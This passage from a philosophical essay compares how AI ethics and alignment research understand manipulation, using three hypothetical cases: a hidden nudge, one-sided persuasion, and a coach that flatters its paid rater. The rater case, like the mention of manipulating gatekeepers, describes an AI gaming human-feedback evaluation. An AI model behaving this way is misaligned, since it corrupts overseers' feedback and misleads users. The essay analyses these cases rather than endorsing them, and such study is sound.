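**A hidden nudge.** A healthy user asks the coach to help them run three times a week. Each morning, the coach shows "Start run" first and puts "Skip today" on a second screen. The user never notices this, runs more often and is glad.

**One-sided persuasion.** A very capable assistant openly tells a user that it wants them to support a new motorway. It gives forty accurate points in favour and none against, and the user changes sides.

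A company pays someone to rate the coach's replies. The coach compliments the rater's questions. The rater enjoys this and gives a higher score than the advice deserves, but loses nothing by doing so.

| Argument | Hidden nudge | One-sided persuasion | Flattered rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | Objectionable, because the user can't weigh what they don't notice | Probably acceptable, because the user can weigh every point | Objectionable, because the compliment says nothing about the advice |
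| Interests | Acceptable | Depends on how the motorway affects the user | Acceptable as far as the rater is concerned |
| Endorsement | Acceptable | Objectionable if the missing points would have changed the user's mind | Objectionable if the rater would want to score only the advice |
| Power | Acceptable if the company doesn't exploit it | Objectionable, because the user can't match the assistant | Mostly acceptable, because the rater isn't dependent on the coach |
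| Control | Acceptable | Acceptable, unless the subject is how to oversee AI | Objectionable |

German motorways already use something like the hidden nudge. Gabriel and colleagues describe lines painted across the road that get closer together before dangerous stretches. This makes drivers feel they are speeding up, so they slow down. Defenders of nudges sometimes add that influence is unavoidable, since every screen has to show something first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a man on a crowded subway train is bound to bump into people, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. The coach's user has a much weaker complaint than the rival, because they asked for help with this goal. The company could probably remove the complaint altogether by explaining in advance how it arranges the screen.

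One-sided persuasion is the hardest case for the respect argument. Barristers present only favourable facts in court, and this is acceptable largely because an opposing barrister replies, whereas an assistant's user may hear from nobody who can match it. Defenders of the respect argument could say that choosing only favourable facts misuses the user's reasoning, and El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the features that help AI systems persuade. But the endorsement and power arguments better explain why the courtroom differs. They also fit the persuasion trials, in which AI systems changed people's minds mostly by making a large number of claims.

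In the rater's case, someone who cares only about interests could point to later users who get hurt because the coach learned to flatter. That is a good reason to prevent the flattery, but on this account only the later users have a complaint. Carroll and colleagues suggest that standard training on human feedback resembles the "final" rule in their table, because people judge a reply after reading it, when any flattery has already influenced them.

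### Whether the two fields hold different theories

The 2021 alignment definition is the best evidence that AI ethics and alignment research mean different things by "manipulation." It requires that the person's response benefit the agent, which Kenton and colleagues acknowledge isn't standard in discussions of human manipulators, and it leaves open whether manipulation is always wrong. The control argument also covers the two forms that most worry Kenton and colleagues, manipulation of raters and of gatekeepers. An ethicist who starts from what a company owes its customers could easily overlook an assistant that flatters its raters.

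But the benefit condition is there to exclude random errors and isn't a rival theory of why manipulation is wrong. The definition answers the identification question and leaves the evaluation question open, which is compatible with all five arguments.

The fields have also borrowed from each other. The 2021 definition drew on philosophers' work, and Kenton and Tom Everitt, who helped write it, later worked with the philosophers Susser and Vallor on El-Sayed and colleagues' paper, which describes manipulation as a pro tanto wrong because it fails to respect autonomy. Joint papers are limited evidence of agreement, since co-authors can endorse the same list of concerns while disagreeing about which one is fundamental.

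The disagreements within each field are stronger evidence. Among philosophers, Tarsney judges influence by its effects, while Susser and colleagues, who define manipulation as hidden influence, judge it by how it works. Anne Barnhill adds that the faulty state of mind a manipulator causes is typically against the manipulated person's interests, which Noggle's 1996 account doesn't require. These philosophers would probably disagree about the hidden nudge at least as much as an ethicist and an alignment researcher would.

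Alignment researchers disagree about both covertness and what a system should be aligned with. Kenton and colleagues summarise Gabriel's list of options, which includes a person's instructions, their informed preferences, their well-being and the values of society. The informed preferences option is close to the endorsement argument, and the well-being option is close to the interests argument. Gabriel leaned towards the values of society.

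Some disputes don't follow the boundary between AI ethics and alignment research. Berger criticises behavioural definitions of deception, including Tarsney's. Both worry about people losing control of AI, but Tarsney thinks a definition that doesn't refer to mental states is more useful for addressing that risk.

The word "manipulation" covers different theories, but a researcher's field is a poor guide to which one they hold. The main exception is the control argument, which is much more prominent in alignment research. Even this difference may be one of emphasis, because an ethicist could accept that corrupting a rater's judgement is dangerous and add that it is disrespectful. Giving the three cases to researchers from both fields would test this directly, by showing whether their field predicts their answers better than their views on harm and autonomy do.

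### Agreeing on what to do

People often agree that something is wrong without agreeing on why. An AI coach might win high ratings by praising an injured user's plan and leaving out the risk. If the user trusts the coach, would have rested had they known the facts, and gets hurt, all five arguments count against what the coach did. The company can fix the problem without choosing between the arguments. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic for a similar reason. People manage to help friends whose preferences change, in ways most of us find acceptable, although nobody has a complete theory of how to do it.

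It is harder to agree when a company has to choose what to measure. Klenk compares definitions to searchlights, which light up some things and leave others dark, and expects designers who start from different definitions to build different products. For example, a company that measures only injuries will miss the flattered rater, while one that looks only for hidden tactics will approve the motorway campaign.

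The theories also differ on whether consent excuses manipulation. On the respect argument, informed consent might remove most of the objection. On the interests argument, consent matters less if the user is still harmed. On the control argument, it hardly matters, because a rater who has agreed to be flattered will still score the coach too highly.
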